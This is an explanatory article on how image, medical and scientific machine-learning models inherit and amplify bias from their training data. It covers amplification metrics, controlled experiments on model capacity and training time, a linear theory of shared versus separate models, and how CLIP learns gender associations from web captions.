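# How AI models inherit and amplify bias from image, medical and scientific training data

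## What it means for a model to inherit or amplify bias

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers gather a large set of examples, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its outputs fit the data well. When the training data is lopsided, the model is usually lopsided in the same way, and sometimes more so. This happens with text, photographs, medical scans, protein sequences, chemical reactions and weather records.

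Hail prediction is a simple example of how a model can inherit bias. In the United States, hail records often depend on people seeing and reporting storms. More people are around to see hail in cities and near roads than in open country, so the reports partly reflect where people live. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021), in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences*, warned that a model trained on those reports might predict too much hail in towns and too little in the countryside. This could happen even if the training went perfectly, because the model would have faithfully learned a skewed record of the weather.

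### Two senses of the word

An engineer would call the hail model biased because its errors lean in one direction, which is known as systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from random error, which can spoil any single result but averages out over many. A thermometer that always reads a degree low is biased in this sense, and so is a forecast model that consistently predicts temperatures that are too low.

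In public debate, "bias" usually means social bias, a systematic association or difference in treatment tied to a group of people. For example, an image model that links engineers with men has a social bias. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) calls the term overloaded and gives the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces. The social and statistical meanings overlap here because the survey's result is statistically distorted by leaving out a group of people, the unemployed.

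Better measurement can settle whether a forecast's temperatures are too low, but a model can be perfectly accurate and still be socially biased. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched reality. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use this case to argue that someone still has to decide whether matching reality is the right goal, and that the people affected should have a say.

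The two senses are still worth studying together, because skewed data produces both in the same way and one often turns into the other. *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences* (McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tornado prediction. Many counties in the southeastern United States have poor low-level radar coverage, partly because radar beams travel in straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them. A model that relied on the national radar network could miss tornadoes there, leaving those communities with worse warnings. Air quality data has a similar problem. McGovern and colleagues noted in 2021 that the country's roughly 5,500 low-cost PurpleAir sensors are mostly in neighbourhoods that are whiter and richer than the national average.

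### Inheritance, amplification and performance gaps

A model inherits bias when a skew in its training data causes a skew in the model. A matching skew in the data and the model is some evidence of this, but the model's skew could have another cause. Researchers get better evidence by training the same model on versions of a dataset that differ only in their mix of examples, then checking whether the model's skew changes with the mix.

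In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the share of men and women in the training data for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here benign and malignant. They built seven training sets, ranging from all male patients to all female, and tested every model on a balanced set. The plain version of the model did better on men when trained only or mostly on men, and about equally well on both sexes when trained on an even mix. This is what we would expect if the model inherited bias from its training data, but mostly female training sets gave women no comparable advantage.

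The results for age were different. Patients aged 50 or under got the most accurate results with every training mix, even when they supplied 5% of the images and patients over 80 supplied 35%. The age mix of the training data therefore cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes make lesions harder to read on older skin.

The age result is an example of a performance gap, a difference in accuracy or error rate between groups or between kinds of case. To find one, a researcher needs only a test set that records which group each case belongs to, but the gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Sometimes the model has seen too few examples. McGovern and colleagues report that solar forecasts for Oklahoma had larger errors in the state's Panhandle because Panhandle weather made up little of the training data. That finding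 doesn't imply that the forecasts consistently predicted too much sun or too little.

Bias amplification is a skew in a model's output that is larger than the skew in comparable training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with the automatic scoring of work by English language learners, puts the idea as a subtraction:

amplification = (difference between groups in the model's outputs) − (difference between groups in the labelled data)

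If the data favours one group, a positive result means the model exaggerates the difference, zero means the model reproduces it, and a negative result means the model shrinks it.

Measuring amplification means subtracting the bias in the training data from the bias in the model's outputs, using the same category, groups and counting method for both. Comparing the model with the real world doesn't isolate amplification, since a model can differ from the world merely because its data did. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, show how much the result depends on the baseline. They asked a language model to fill in pronouns for various occupations, then scored the same outputs against several baselines. Amplification was about 0.14 against an even split of "he" and "she", about 0.04 against counts from Wikipedia, and about −0.13 against US labour statistics. Only the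 Wikipedia figure comes close to measuring amplification, because Wikipedia was part of the model's training text.

A performance gap between groups also doesn't show whether a model has amplified bias. In a hypothetical dataset from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of 40 women are painting, and a classifier is right about every man. Suppose it labels 34 women as painting, including four who aren't, or labels only 26 because it misses four who are. In both cases, its accuracy on women is 90%, ten points lower than on men, but it exaggerates the link between women and painting only when it labels 34.

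### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 100 images of people cooking, 70 of which show women. A model trained on it has to label the cook as a woman or a man in 100 new images, 70 of which also show women. In each new image the cook is a small figure with their back turned, so the model can rely only on what it learned from the training set, that the cook is a woman 70% of the time.

Suppose 70% of a model's training examples are labeled "woman", and the model must label 100 new cases with no other information to distinguish them. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will output "woman" 100 times, amplifying the share in the data by 30 percentage points. If it picks answers at random in proportion to what it learned, it will output "woman" about 70 times, inheriting the skew without adding to it. The model's estimate is the same and correct in both cases, so the extra 30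 points come entirely from the rule that turns the estimate into an answer.

The version that amplifies bias is more accurate. Always answering "woman" is right 70 times in 100, while sampling is right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), so a developer who selects for accuracy will also select for amplification. The sampling version doesn't amplify bias, but it still has a large performance gap, classifying about 70% of the women and 30% of the men correctly.

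Most real images contain only partial evidence of their class. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, analysed an idealised version of this situation, in which the measurements for each of two classes follow bell curves of equal spread and the classifier is the most accurate one possible. How much the classifier over-predicts the majority class then depends on the majority's true share *p* and the distance *D* between the averages of the two classes, in units of their spread.

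excess = 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p*Φ(β − *D*/2), where β = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For the cooking example, *p* is 0.7. The formula gives a classifier that outputs "woman" 73% of the time when the classes are well apart (*D* = 2), which is close to the true share. This rises to 83% at *D* = 1 and 96% at *D* = 0.5, because the classifier relies more on the base rate when the image provides less evidence. If the data are evenly split, the excess is zero at every distance.

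This classifier is already as accurate as any can be, so removing its excess must make it less accurate. Leino and colleagues therefore call this part of amplification unavoidable. They also identify another part, which arises when training data is scarce, that developers can remove without losing accuracy.

Image generators work more like the sampling version, which can inherit a bias without amplifying it but doesn't always. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which 58% of the images are female and 42% are male. The basic generator nearly reproduced those shares. Deeper generators, with more layers of abstraction, increased the imbalance, but a shallow network with about as many weights as a deep one did not.

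### Models that train in stages

The comparison is easy for the cooking model because it was trained once, on one dataset. Developers train most current systems in at least two rounds. In pretraining, the first round, they train a general model at large scale. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. A foundation model is one that developers pretrain on broad data and then use for many tasks. Using it on a task without any training examples for that task is called zero-shot use.

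An encoder in such a model turns each image, sequence or structure into a list of numbers called an embedding, or learned representation. Similar inputs get embeddings that lie close together. To find out what information an embedding contains, researchers keep the encoder fixed and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only the embeddings as input. If the probe can predict a patient's sex from the embedding of a chest X-ray, the embedding contains that information, but the full model may not use it when making a diagnosis.

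A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but doesn't cause it, so it may fail elsewhere. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) deliberately created one in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by choosing training photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The resulting classifier was more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in view, so it will make errors on photographs of cats sitting on people's laps. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

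Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on photographs with no people in them at all. It remained highly sensitive to people. They explain how this can happen with a model that merely multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. During fine-tuning, each example changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(prediction − correct label) × the example's own features

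If a feature is absent from every fine-tuning example, the change to its weight is always zero, and whatever pretraining put there stays.

Balancing the feature in the fine-tuning data sometimes removes the inherited bias, but not always. In another experiment, the same researchers pretrained a model on faces in which old men and young women were over-represented, then retrained only its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced for age. The model still tended to predict "old" for men. When the researchers planted an artificial cue, a yellow square in the corner of the image, balanced data removed the model's dependence on it, provided that fine-tuning could change every layer.

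Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned vision models can inherit bias from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with little loss of performance. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that social bias in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, had little effect on the bias of larger systems built on it, because their internal representations converged during training whichever version of CLIP they started from. Bias in a pretrained model is therefore a reason to test the finished system, but it doesn't establish that the finished system is biased. The evidence is still fairly new, and according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), researchers have studied this kind of transfer mostly in language models.

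### Where skew enters

Skew can enter at four points: which cases people collect, how they label them, what the training objective rewards, and how the system chooses or thresholds its outputs. Suresh and Guttag divide the sources of harm more finely, into six, and *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes a later version of their list with a seventh, "learning bias", for modelling choices that widen differences between groups.

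Which remedy will work depends on where the bias enters. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. The problem is in data collection, so the detector improves when she adds more photographs of women. A colleague whose model marks down female job candidates tries the same approach, but this doesn't help because the problem is in the labels. They are ratings that people gave to past candidates, so more data of the same kind only repeats the same judgements.

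Collection covers every step that decides which cases end up in the dataset, including filtering. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled pictures, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture comes from Pakistan or India. Representative sampling would not entirely solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population would still supply only 5% of the sample. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison of 131 CLIP models in which the choice of pretraining dataset, and of the filter used to clean it, was the strongest predictor of a model's bias.

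Labels can be wrong even when the right cases are present. People who report wind speeds tend to overestimate them and to favour multiples of five, so a model trained on their reports learns to predict winds that are too strong. Instruments can be biased too, and radar-based estimates have a known tendency to overpredict hail. If nobody sees a hailstorm, it is missing from the reports, and if the dataset then records "no hail" for that place and day, the label is also wrong.

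A model inherits bias from the way its training data was collected and labelled. Amplification means the model adds to the bias already in that data, so the added bias must come from how the model is trained or how it produces its outputs.

The training objective is the score that training tries to improve, usually the average error over all examples. A group that supplies 1% of the examples has roughly 1% of the weight in that average, so a model can neglect the group with almost no effect on its score. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed formally in *When majority rules, minority loses* that when one group heavily outnumbers another, standard training can yield a predictor that captures little beyond the majority's traits. They also derived a minimum for the additional training needed to do better. Rebalancing the examples can overcorrect. Because tornadoes are rare, developers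 sometimes resample a 99-to-1 dataset to an even split, but McGovern and colleagues caution that the resulting model may predict tornadoes far too often.

The last step turns a model's internal estimate into an answer. This is where the model in the cooking example applies the rule of always choosing the most likely answer, and where a classifier applies a threshold, the score above which it answers "yes". The choice of threshold can account for most of a measured effect. In 2021, Wang and Russakovsky re-examined a model that labelled 75.6% of the people in a set of photographs as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold until the shares matched, without retraining the model, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

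## Image classifiers and the conditions for amplification

### The first measurements

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first metric for bias amplification. They used two sets of photographs to test whether image models exaggerate the link between a person's gender and what that person is doing. The first, imSitu, labels each picture with a verb for the activity and a table of who or what fills each role, so a picture of cooking might list a woman as the cook. They dropped verbs that don't centre on people, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. The second, COCO, records which everyday objects appear in each picture but has no gender labels. They therefore took gender from the captions, discarded images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept the 66 objects that often appear with people.

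Both datasets were already skewed before training. For nearly 47% of the verbs in imSitu, one gender filled the main role at least 70% of the time.

The models scored the activity (or objects) and the gender together. This helps when part of a picture is unclear, because a model that recognises cooking can guess that the blurred thing in the cook's hand is a spatula. It also lets the model treat cooking as evidence that the cook is a woman. In the imSitu training set, the cook was a woman in 66% of the cooking images. In the model's predictions for new images, the figure was 84%. (The paper's abstract reports the same result as a rise from 33% to 68%, which is women's share minus men's.)

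The metric starts from a bias score for each activity or object *o* and gender *g*:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = (images with *o* and *g*) / (images with *o* and either gender)

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues took the gender with more than half of the training images and subtracted its training score from its score in the predictions. The average difference was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO, rising to 0.072 and 0.081 for the most skewed labels. Only 46% of the imSitu verbs showed any amplification, so the average reflects some large shifts. For example, men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the predictions.

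To correct this, Zhao and colleagues constrained the model's predictions without retraining it. For each activity, men's share of the predictions had to stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Their algorithm labels every image, checks the shares, penalises the over-predicted combinations and labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. On test images, this cut average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. But men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

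The constraint method needs a large batch of images at once and assumes that new images have the same gender mix as the training set. It is now mainly of historical interest. The constraints removed about half of the measured amplification in the COCO predictions, whereas Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of it from the same predictions by adjusting the gender predictor's threshold.

### The direction of the bias

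Wang and Russakovsky also found problems with the first metric. If a model's predictions pair men with keyboards too often, the model might be predicting keyboards because it has recognised a man, or predicting men because it has recognised a keyboard. The metric compares predicted genders with predicted objects, so it can't distinguish these errors, which a developer would have to fix in different parts of the system.

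Their directional metric fixes one side at its true value. For a group *a*, such as men, and a task label *t*, such as "keyboard", it measures one of two differences:

group to task: Δ = P(model predicts *t*, given *a*) − P(*t*, given *a*)

task to group: Δ = P(model predicts *a*, given *t*) − P(*a*, given *t*)

The metric then averages over all pairs of groups and labels:

amplification = average of [*y*Δ + (1 − *y*)(−Δ)], where *y* = 1 if P(*a* and *t*) > P(*a*) × P(*t*), and 0 otherwise

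Δ is how much more often the model makes the prediction than it should, and *y* indicates whether the group and the label occur together more often than chance. Predicting the pair too often counts as amplification if they do, and predicting it too rarely counts if they occur together less often than chance.

The comparison with chance matters when one group is larger than the other. Suppose a dataset has 90 men, 30 of whom are reading, and 30 women, 20 of whom are reading. Women are twice as likely as men to be reading (67% against 33%). If a model identifies everyone's gender correctly but labels every woman as reading and no man as reading, it exaggerates the pattern.

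- The first metric looks at who makes up the readers. Men are 30 of the 50, or 60%, so it treats reading as a male activity. Men's share of the predicted readers is zero, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, a large reduction in bias.
- The directional metric looks at how often each group reads. The rate for women rises by 0.33, and the rate for men, who read less than chance would suggest, falls by 0.33. Both changes count as amplification, so the group-to-task score is +0.33.

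This happened in the COCO results, where the dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the first metric classed ovens as male-associated, even though men were under-represented near ovens relative to their share of the dataset. The model widened this gap by under-predicting men with ovens, and the metric counted the change as a bias reduction of 0.10.

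The first metric can also give different scores to equal exaggerations. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group do something, compared with 10 of 50 in another. A model that wrongly predicts that nobody in the second group does it scores 0.2, but one that wrongly predicts that everybody in the first group does it scores 0.033. The directional metric gives 0.1 in both cases.

The example of keyboards shows why the direction of amplification matters. Men appeared in 70% of the COCO images with keyboards and in 83% of the model's predictions. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the directions, they found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely for men (0.20% of images, against a true rate of 0.32%) but predicted men too often in images that had keyboards (78%). The error therefore lay in the gender predictor rather than the object detector.

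They then trained models on COCO images in which they had covered the people, either with noise or completely. Hiding the people should reduce gender's influence on the predicted objects and make the model rely more on objects to guess gender.

| Measure | Person visible | Covered with noise | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First metric | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Group to task | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
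| Task to group | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

The directional scores moved in opposite directions, as expected, while the first metric showed only an increase. The scores for the two kinds of covering were too close to tell apart, given how much they varied between training runs.

Models that differ only in their random starting point usually have similar accuracy, but their fairness scores can differ a good deal. When Wang and Russakovsky compared three common network designs on face images, they couldn't tell which amplified bias most. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars.

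Developers can eliminate task-to-group amplification by not predicting gender, for instance by having a captioning system write "person". Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get gendered words right, reduced task-to-group amplification in some images but added stereotyped errors about the rest of the scene.

### Cues that the labels leave out

The directional metric still depends on the labels. If half of the cooks in a dataset are women, it shows no association between women and cooking, and so nothing to amplify. But suppose most of the women in those pictures wear hairnets, most of the men don't, and the hairnets aren't labelled. A model could use the hairnets to predict gender, and its predictions could be skewed even though the labels are balanced.

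Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose a metric for this case, which they call directional predictability amplification. To measure bias from group to task, they train a small auxiliary model to guess the task label from the person's group. They do this once with the true labels and once with the labels that the main model predicted. If the group is a better guide to the predicted labels than to the true ones, the main model has strengthened the association:

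DPA = (*M* − *D*) / (*M* + *D*)

Here *M* is how well the auxiliary model guesses the main model's predicted labels, and *D* is how well it guesses the true ones. Ordinary mistakes by the main model would distort the comparison, so the method first adds random errors to the true labels until both sets are equally accurate.

One test of the metric, DPA, used 6,156 COCO images, chosen so that each of 12 objects appeared equally often with men and women. As more of the person in each image was covered, DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the older directional metric stayed at exactly zero. A separate analysis showed that the model also relied more on the background, including unlabelled things such as skis.

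Tokas and colleagues also trained nine image models on imSitu. On a balanced version of the data, the models ranked in the same order on DPA as on a separate measure of how strongly gender influenced their predictions. On an unbalanced version, the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. The choice of metric could still change the conclusion. On the unbalanced data, all nine models scored slightly negative on the older directional metric, but four scored slightly positive on DPA.

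DPA, the newer metric, isn't always the better choice. If 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a quarter of each group is hired, the older metric correctly shows no association. DPA treats the data as biased because the numbers in each category are unequal, so it may underestimate the bias a model adds. It also gives one overall score, so amplification for cooking could cancel out a reduction for gardening.

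Other researchers have adapted the idea to recommender systems and to image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a directional metric for image captions. An older metric's scores for captions can depend on which language encoder the researcher picks. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predictions only with the test set's true labels, which avoids errors when the training and test sets differ in composition. This makes the score more stable, but when the sets do differ, the score no longer measures amplification relative to the training data.

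### A bias that researchers can adjust

With real photographs, it's hard to work out why a model amplifies bias, because nobody controls how strong the bias is or how easy it is to recognise a person's group. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an artificial version of the problem in which they controlled both.

They started with standard collections of small images, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They randomly labeled half the classes positive and half negative, and trained a model to predict an image's label. To represent two social groups, they inverted some images, making light areas dark and dark areas light, and left the rest unaltered. They inverted positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and negative images at a rate of ½ + ε, so ε set the strength of the bias. At ε = 0.3, for instance, 20% of the positive images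 and 80% of the negative images are inverted. A model could then get 80% of the answers right by checking only for inversion.

They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the classes and measured group-to-task amplification. There was none at ε = 0, where the data had no bias to amplify. Amplification generally grew as the bias grew, then disappeared as ε approached ½, where inversion fully predicts the answer and the bias cannot be exaggerated further.

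Hall and colleagues varied model capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern a model can learn. They changed the number of layers, the width of each layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. In each case, amplification was lowest at a middle setting and rose on either side. They suggest that a small model relies on inversion because it can't learn much else, while a large model can learn the objects and also use inversion to become more confident.

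Accuracy is an imperfect guide to bias amplification. Deeper and wider networks kept getting more accurate, even in the range where they amplified bias more. The weight decay that gave the best accuracy (0.00019) was also weaker than the one that gave the least amplification (0.00052), so a developer may have to give up a little accuracy to minimize amplification.

Amplification was weakly linked to overconfidence. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. As overconfidence rose, amplification rose among large models but fell among small ones.

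More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was reasonably large. Amplification was also lower with very small datasets. Hall and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the models learning accidental patterns in the few images they had and missing the real association with inversion.

### What a model learns first

Amplification changed most during training. At ε = 0.3, it was highest near the start. The model quickly became accurate on images that fitted the overall pattern, such as inverted negatives, but did very badly on the exceptions. As it learned to recognise the objects, its accuracy on the exceptions improved and amplification fell, apart from a slight rise near the end.

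Hall and colleagues suspected this happened because inversion is easier to recognise than objects. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups. Early in training, the model now reduced the bias instead of amplifying it.

Another test directly controlled how hard the group and the class were to recognise by overlaying two pictures. One picture (an aeroplane, say) determined the class, which was the correct answer, and the other (a bird) determined the group. The model reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture. This is good evidence that, at least in these experiments, amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

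How far this carries over to people is less certain, because the study used artificial groups, only two at a time, and yes-or-no tasks on tiny images. Checking the condition in a real system may also require a model that predicts people's gender or ethnicity, which a developer may have good reason not to build.

A test in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) suggests that how easily a model can recognise the group also matters in medical imaging. The researchers mislabelled 25% of the patients with a disease in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the correct ones, then tested all of them on correct labels. The more easily a model could tell the two groups apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. When the groups look alike, a model applies what it learned from the correctly labelled patients to everyone. These models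 inherited an error in the labels but didn't necessarily amplify it.

Training time also matters when a group is simply rare. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image set from 5,000 training images to 50. For about 60 passes through the data, ResNet-18, a standard network, classified almost none of the rare class correctly. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90% training accuracy on that class as on the dataset overall. The delay was generally shorter for larger networks but never disappeared.

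In a related experiment, where the minority made up about 3% of the data, researchers first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued training it on all the data. This second stage changed the weights by only 0.6% but took 469 passes. A developer who stops training as soon as overall accuracy looks good may get a model that has barely learned the minority. Such a model would perform worse on the minority, but that isn't evidence of amplification.

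### Many weak clues

In Hall and colleagues' experiments, unbiased data produced no amplification. Leino and colleagues found that a classifier can favour one class even when the classes are the same size. Their measure is simpler and involves no groups. It is the share of cases the model assigns to a class minus the class's true share.

Suppose a classifier has to tell birds from frogs. It has one strong clue for each animal and hundreds of weak clues, most of which point towards "frog". An ideal classifier would give each weak clue very little weight. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to give the weak clues too much weight when examples are scarce. Each excess is small, but together they can make the model predict "frog" too often. Leino and colleagues call this feature-wise bias amplification.

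In their simulations with equal numbers of each class, the bias grew as they added weak clues favoring one class and shrank as they added training examples. It appeared consistently in several kinds of linear classifier trained by gradient descent but was weaker or nearly absent in similar classifiers trained by other methods, so the training procedure was at least partly responsible.

Their most effective remedy keeps the features with the most influence in each direction and removes the rest, as long as accuracy on the training data doesn't fall. They tried it on a network that predicts which celebrity faces annotators had labelled "attractive". The classes were almost equal in size, but the network over-predicted one of them by 7.7 percentage points. Removing weak features cut this to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. The remedy doesn't always work. On a dataset called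 colon, it only reduced the bias from 23.1 points to 22.6.

The evidence is stronger for the remedy than for the explanation, at least in image networks. The features in the celebrity network were split almost evenly, with 50.2% pointing towards one class and 49.8% towards the other. A second remedy, which only equalised the number of features on each side, had no measurable effect in that network.

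### Groups that are easier to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Hall and colleagues' models, for example, relied on inversion before they had learned to recognize the objects. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) shows that this bias can widen the gap in accuracy between two groups, even if the groups are the same size and neither is associated with a particular answer.

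They train a separate model for each group and record the difference in accuracy, which shows how much harder one group is than the other. Then they train a single model on both groups and measure the difference again:

amplification factor = (accuracy gap with one shared model) / (accuracy gap with separate models)

A factor above 1 means that training on both groups together made the gap larger. The factor compares a shared model with separate models, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared a model with its data, so a factor above 1 doesn't imply that the model has exaggerated a stereotype.

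In one experiment, a single classifier had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals (the easy group) and medium-sized mammals from carnivores (the hard group), using the same two output labels for both. It eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images the accuracy gap between the groups was larger than expected from training a separate classifier on each group. Over 30 tasks like this, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. LeNet's lower factor doesn't make it a better choice, because the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, which may be why their gaps were small.

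Widening ResNet-18 reduced the amplification factor almost to 1. The factor peaked early in training, so stopping early could make the gap worse. Weight decay made almost no difference, but a penalty on how sharply the outputs change with the input brought the factor below 1.

Bell and Sagun then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs in FairFace, a dataset annotated with each person's perceived race. They gave every racial group the same number of images and the same mix of ages. The model was least accurate on faces labelled Black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was wider than it was between models trained separately on each group. Using a shared model always shifted the difference in accuracy in favour of faces labelled white.

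Equal numbers of images for each group were not enough to give equal accuracy. When Bell and Sagun added images of people labelled Black until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, the accuracy gap between it and every other group shrank. Showing the model the group's existing images twice as often also helped, though less. If a model finds one group harder to classify, developers may need to collect more data for that group than for the others.

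### A mathematical account

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison between shared and separate models, and works out the gaps mathematically for a very simple kind of model. Each example belongs to one of two groups and has *d* features that follow a bell curve. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The weights, the noise and the spread of the features can differ between the groups.

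The model first combines the *d* features into *m* random mixtures, then learns a weight for each mixture. In symbols, its prediction is *x*·*S*η, where *x* is the list of features, *S* is a fixed random table of numbers and η is the list of learned weights. Training chooses η to minimise

average of (correct answer − prediction)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The number of mixtures, *m*, stands in for the size of a neural network, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the average squared errors for the two groups on new data, amplification is

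|*R*₂ − *R*₁| with one shared model / |*R*₂ − *R*₁| with separate models

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for these errors that become exact as the number of examples *n*, the number of features and the size of the model grow in fixed proportion. In simulations, the formulas closely matched the measured errors.

The theory predicts that a shared model can widen the gap even if the groups are the same size and the data contains no spurious correlations, which agrees with what Bell and Sagun observed. It also predicts that the effect depends heavily on model size. These models make especially large errors when they have about as many parameters as training examples. With two equal groups, each separate model gets only half of the examples, so its errors peak at *m* = *n*/2, while the shared model's errors peak at *m* = *n*. If the data has more features than examples, the ratio therefore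 dips below 1 at *m* = *n*/2 and peaks above 1 at *m* = *n*. Even larger models also amplify the gap, but by less.

With very little training or a very strong penalty, the ratio should stay close to 1. With more training, it should generally rise above 1 for models with more parameters than examples and fall below 1 for models with fewer.

Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits randomly coloured red or green. They trained a network to say whether each digit was below 5, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicts a sizeable gap between separate models and almost none for a shared model, because the shared model also learns to read green digits from the cleaner red examples. A convolutional network, much more complicated than the model in the theory, showed the same pattern.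 The experiment is a useful check of a case where sharing reduces the gap, but it didn't test the prediction that sharing can widen it.

The theory's main limitation is that its model is linear. The random mixtures stay fixed, so the model can't learn new features as a real network does, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. The formulas also require roughly bell-shaped data with no missing values, and group labels that are almost entirely correct. To apply them, a developer would have to estimate the spread of the features and the noise in the labels for each group, which is hardest for small minorities. The ratio also measures only the size of each gap, not its direction, so it can equal 1 even if sharing a model changes which group does worse.

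The theory and the experiments partly conflict on how amplification changes during training. In the theory, amplification by large models grows with training and then levels off. Hall and colleagues and Bell and Sagun found that it was highest early in training, although Hall and colleagues measured a different quantity. The results may differ because all the features within a group vary equally in the simulations of training time, so the model has no easy pattern to learn first.

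## How CLIP inherits gender bias from web images

The classifiers in the previous section learned from labels that people had added for training. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced in 2021, learned instead from 400 million images and the captions that accompanied them on the web. These images and captions contained a lot of information about people's gender and occupation, even though no label recorded either. Developers now use CLIP and similar models to search and classify images, including medical ones, and as parts of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so a bias in CLIP can spread to many other systems.

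### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each produces an embedding of length 1, which is a point on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls as they move apart.

Training works through the data in batches of image-caption pairs. For each image, the model has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch, and for each caption it has to pick out the right image. If *v*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i* and *e*ⱼ is the embedding of caption *j*, the model gives the right caption for image *i* a probability of

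exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)/τ)

The learned temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. Training raises these probabilities, and the corresponding ones for captions, by moving each image closer to its own caption and further from the others in the batch.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as increasing the mutual information between the two embeddings, which is how much information each gives about the other. Anything visible in a picture that helps predict its caption is therefore worth encoding, and that often includes a person's apparent gender.

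An appendix to *CLIPCleaner* (2024) explains how CLIP learns similarity from images and captions that occur together in its training data. Minimising CLIP's loss maximises the likelihood of the correct pairings, so after training, the exponential of the scaled similarity estimates the probability of an image and caption occurring together. More precisely, it estimates how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, because the competing captions in each batch come from the same data.

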